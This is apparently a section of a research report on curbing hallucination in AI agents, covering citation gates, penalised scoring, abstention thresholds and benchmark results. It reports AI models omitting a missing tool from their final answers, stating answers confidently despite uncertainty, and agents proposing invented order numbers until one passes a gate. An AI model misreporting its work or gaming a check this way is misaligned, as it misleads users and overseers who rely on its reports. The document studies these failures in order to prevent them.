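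Citations are easier to check for agents than for research reports, because many of the values agents need are exact. Deciding whether a paper supports a medical claim takes judgement, but code can compare an order number with a database record. If the agent has to name the record behind each argument in a tool call, a gate can fetch that record and check the value. If the agent carelessly cited the wrong record, the gate would block a valid refund, which is a nuisance but does no lasting damage.

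Retrieval can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had a task that needed a web search, but the search tool was made unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

A model that answers without the search it needed is guessing, and the way developers score models may encourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses none, a student should never leave a blank.

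Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and about 70 if it guesses, even though guessing adds about 30 errors. A developer who selects for the score will prefer the version that guesses.

A penalty changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c and an abstention scores 0, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). Guessing pays only if

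p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, the guesser in the example drops from 70 points to 40, and the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. This threshold rises to 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9.

Abstaining usually carries a small penalty too, such as the time to look something up. If that penalty is a, the threshold becomes (c − a) / (1 + c). For a refund with c = 9, an agent should act when it is 85% certain if asking the customer carries a penalty of 0.5, but only when it is almost 90% certain if the alternative is a database lookup with a penalty near zero.

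Kalai and colleagues want to change how established benchmarks are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination, because the established ones dominate the leaderboards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several benchmarks that give no credit for uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, which also discourages models from expressing uncertainty.

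The argument shows convincingly that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing the incentive causes. A penalty also works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy reasonably well. A model that is 95% sure of a common misconception will assert it at any of the thresholds above.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises errors. Models answer factual questions without a search tool, and the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

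On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, with 68% of its answers right. Voss (2026) reports a 4.2% hallucination rate for Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. If these figures describe the same runs, they imply the following results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
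| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 2% | 42% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

The 4.2% therefore applies only to the questions Carbon fails to get right. Carbon is wrong on about 2% of all questions, because it abstains on most of those it can't answer correctly. Fable answers more questions correctly, but it also guesses far more often. By this measure, Fable is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. For an agent that moves money, the harm is usually much greater than that.

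The laboratories' documents show that new models do not always abstain more than their predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a net score (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public part of the benchmark. At most 21.5% of its answers can have been wrong, because a higher share would bring its right and wrong answers to more than 100% of the questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, so the change is not visible from the net scores, which were about equal.

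OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. These conversations are harder than usual, so the error rates do not apply to everyday use. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives each model's best score at any effort setting, so users on lower settings may get worse results.

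These rates show how a model tends to behave when it lacks a fact. They don't measure how often an agent will invent an order number, because an agent can look the number up, and a general quiz doesn't test whether it will.

Hesitant wording is a poor signal for a gate to use. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%, for an AUROC of only 0.56. Some of the questions left out what they referred to, much as a customer with two orders might write about "the kettle". The model stated its assumption or pointed out the missing information first in only 27 of 471 answers to such questions.

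The model may have information about its own uncertainty that it leaves out of its answer. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure.

### Combining them with a gate

None of these studies compares a fixed format, retrieval or training to abstain with a gate on the same task. The nearest comparison is the airline test by Zhang, Kweon and Han, which used a simple form of retrieval: displaying the relevant records and rules. This produced most of the gate's gain in pass rate, but only the gate stopped every rule-breaking write. That suggests retrieval can provide much of the improvement in ordinary performance, and that a gate is worth adding to prevent errors that must not happen.

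The methods also depend on one another. For the customer whose kettle arrived cracked and who gave no order number, the format can offer the agent three actions: look up the customer's orders, ask the customer a question, or refund an order and name the record that the order number came from. A model that readily abstains will choose the lookup instead of guessing. If the lookup returns two kettles, the model will ask the customer which one was cracked. When it proposes a refund, the gate checks the record to confirm that the order belongs to this customer and contains a kettle.

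Each part makes the next one easier. The fixed format gives the gate the order number and the record as separate fields, so it does not have to interpret a sentence. Retrieval provides the record to compare with. Abstention gives the agent something useful to do after a refusal. Without it, the agent may propose one invented number after another until one passes the gate or the harness ends the run.

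Training can also reduce the number of errors that reach a gate. Suppose 100 requests lack an order number, the model guesses wrong on all of them and the gate accepts 5% of wrong refunds, so five go through. If training makes the model abstain on 80 of the requests, only one wrong refund goes through, as long as the gate catches the remaining guesses at the same rate. A gate based on agreement may catch a smaller share, because the remaining guesses are likely to be the ones the model repeats.

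A badly chosen format can undo the benefit of retrieval and training to abstain. A model that abstains in a chat may fill in a required field every time, so a developer has to test abstention in the format the agent will use. One test is to delete the order numbers from the messages and records in past requests and count how often the agent still supplies one.
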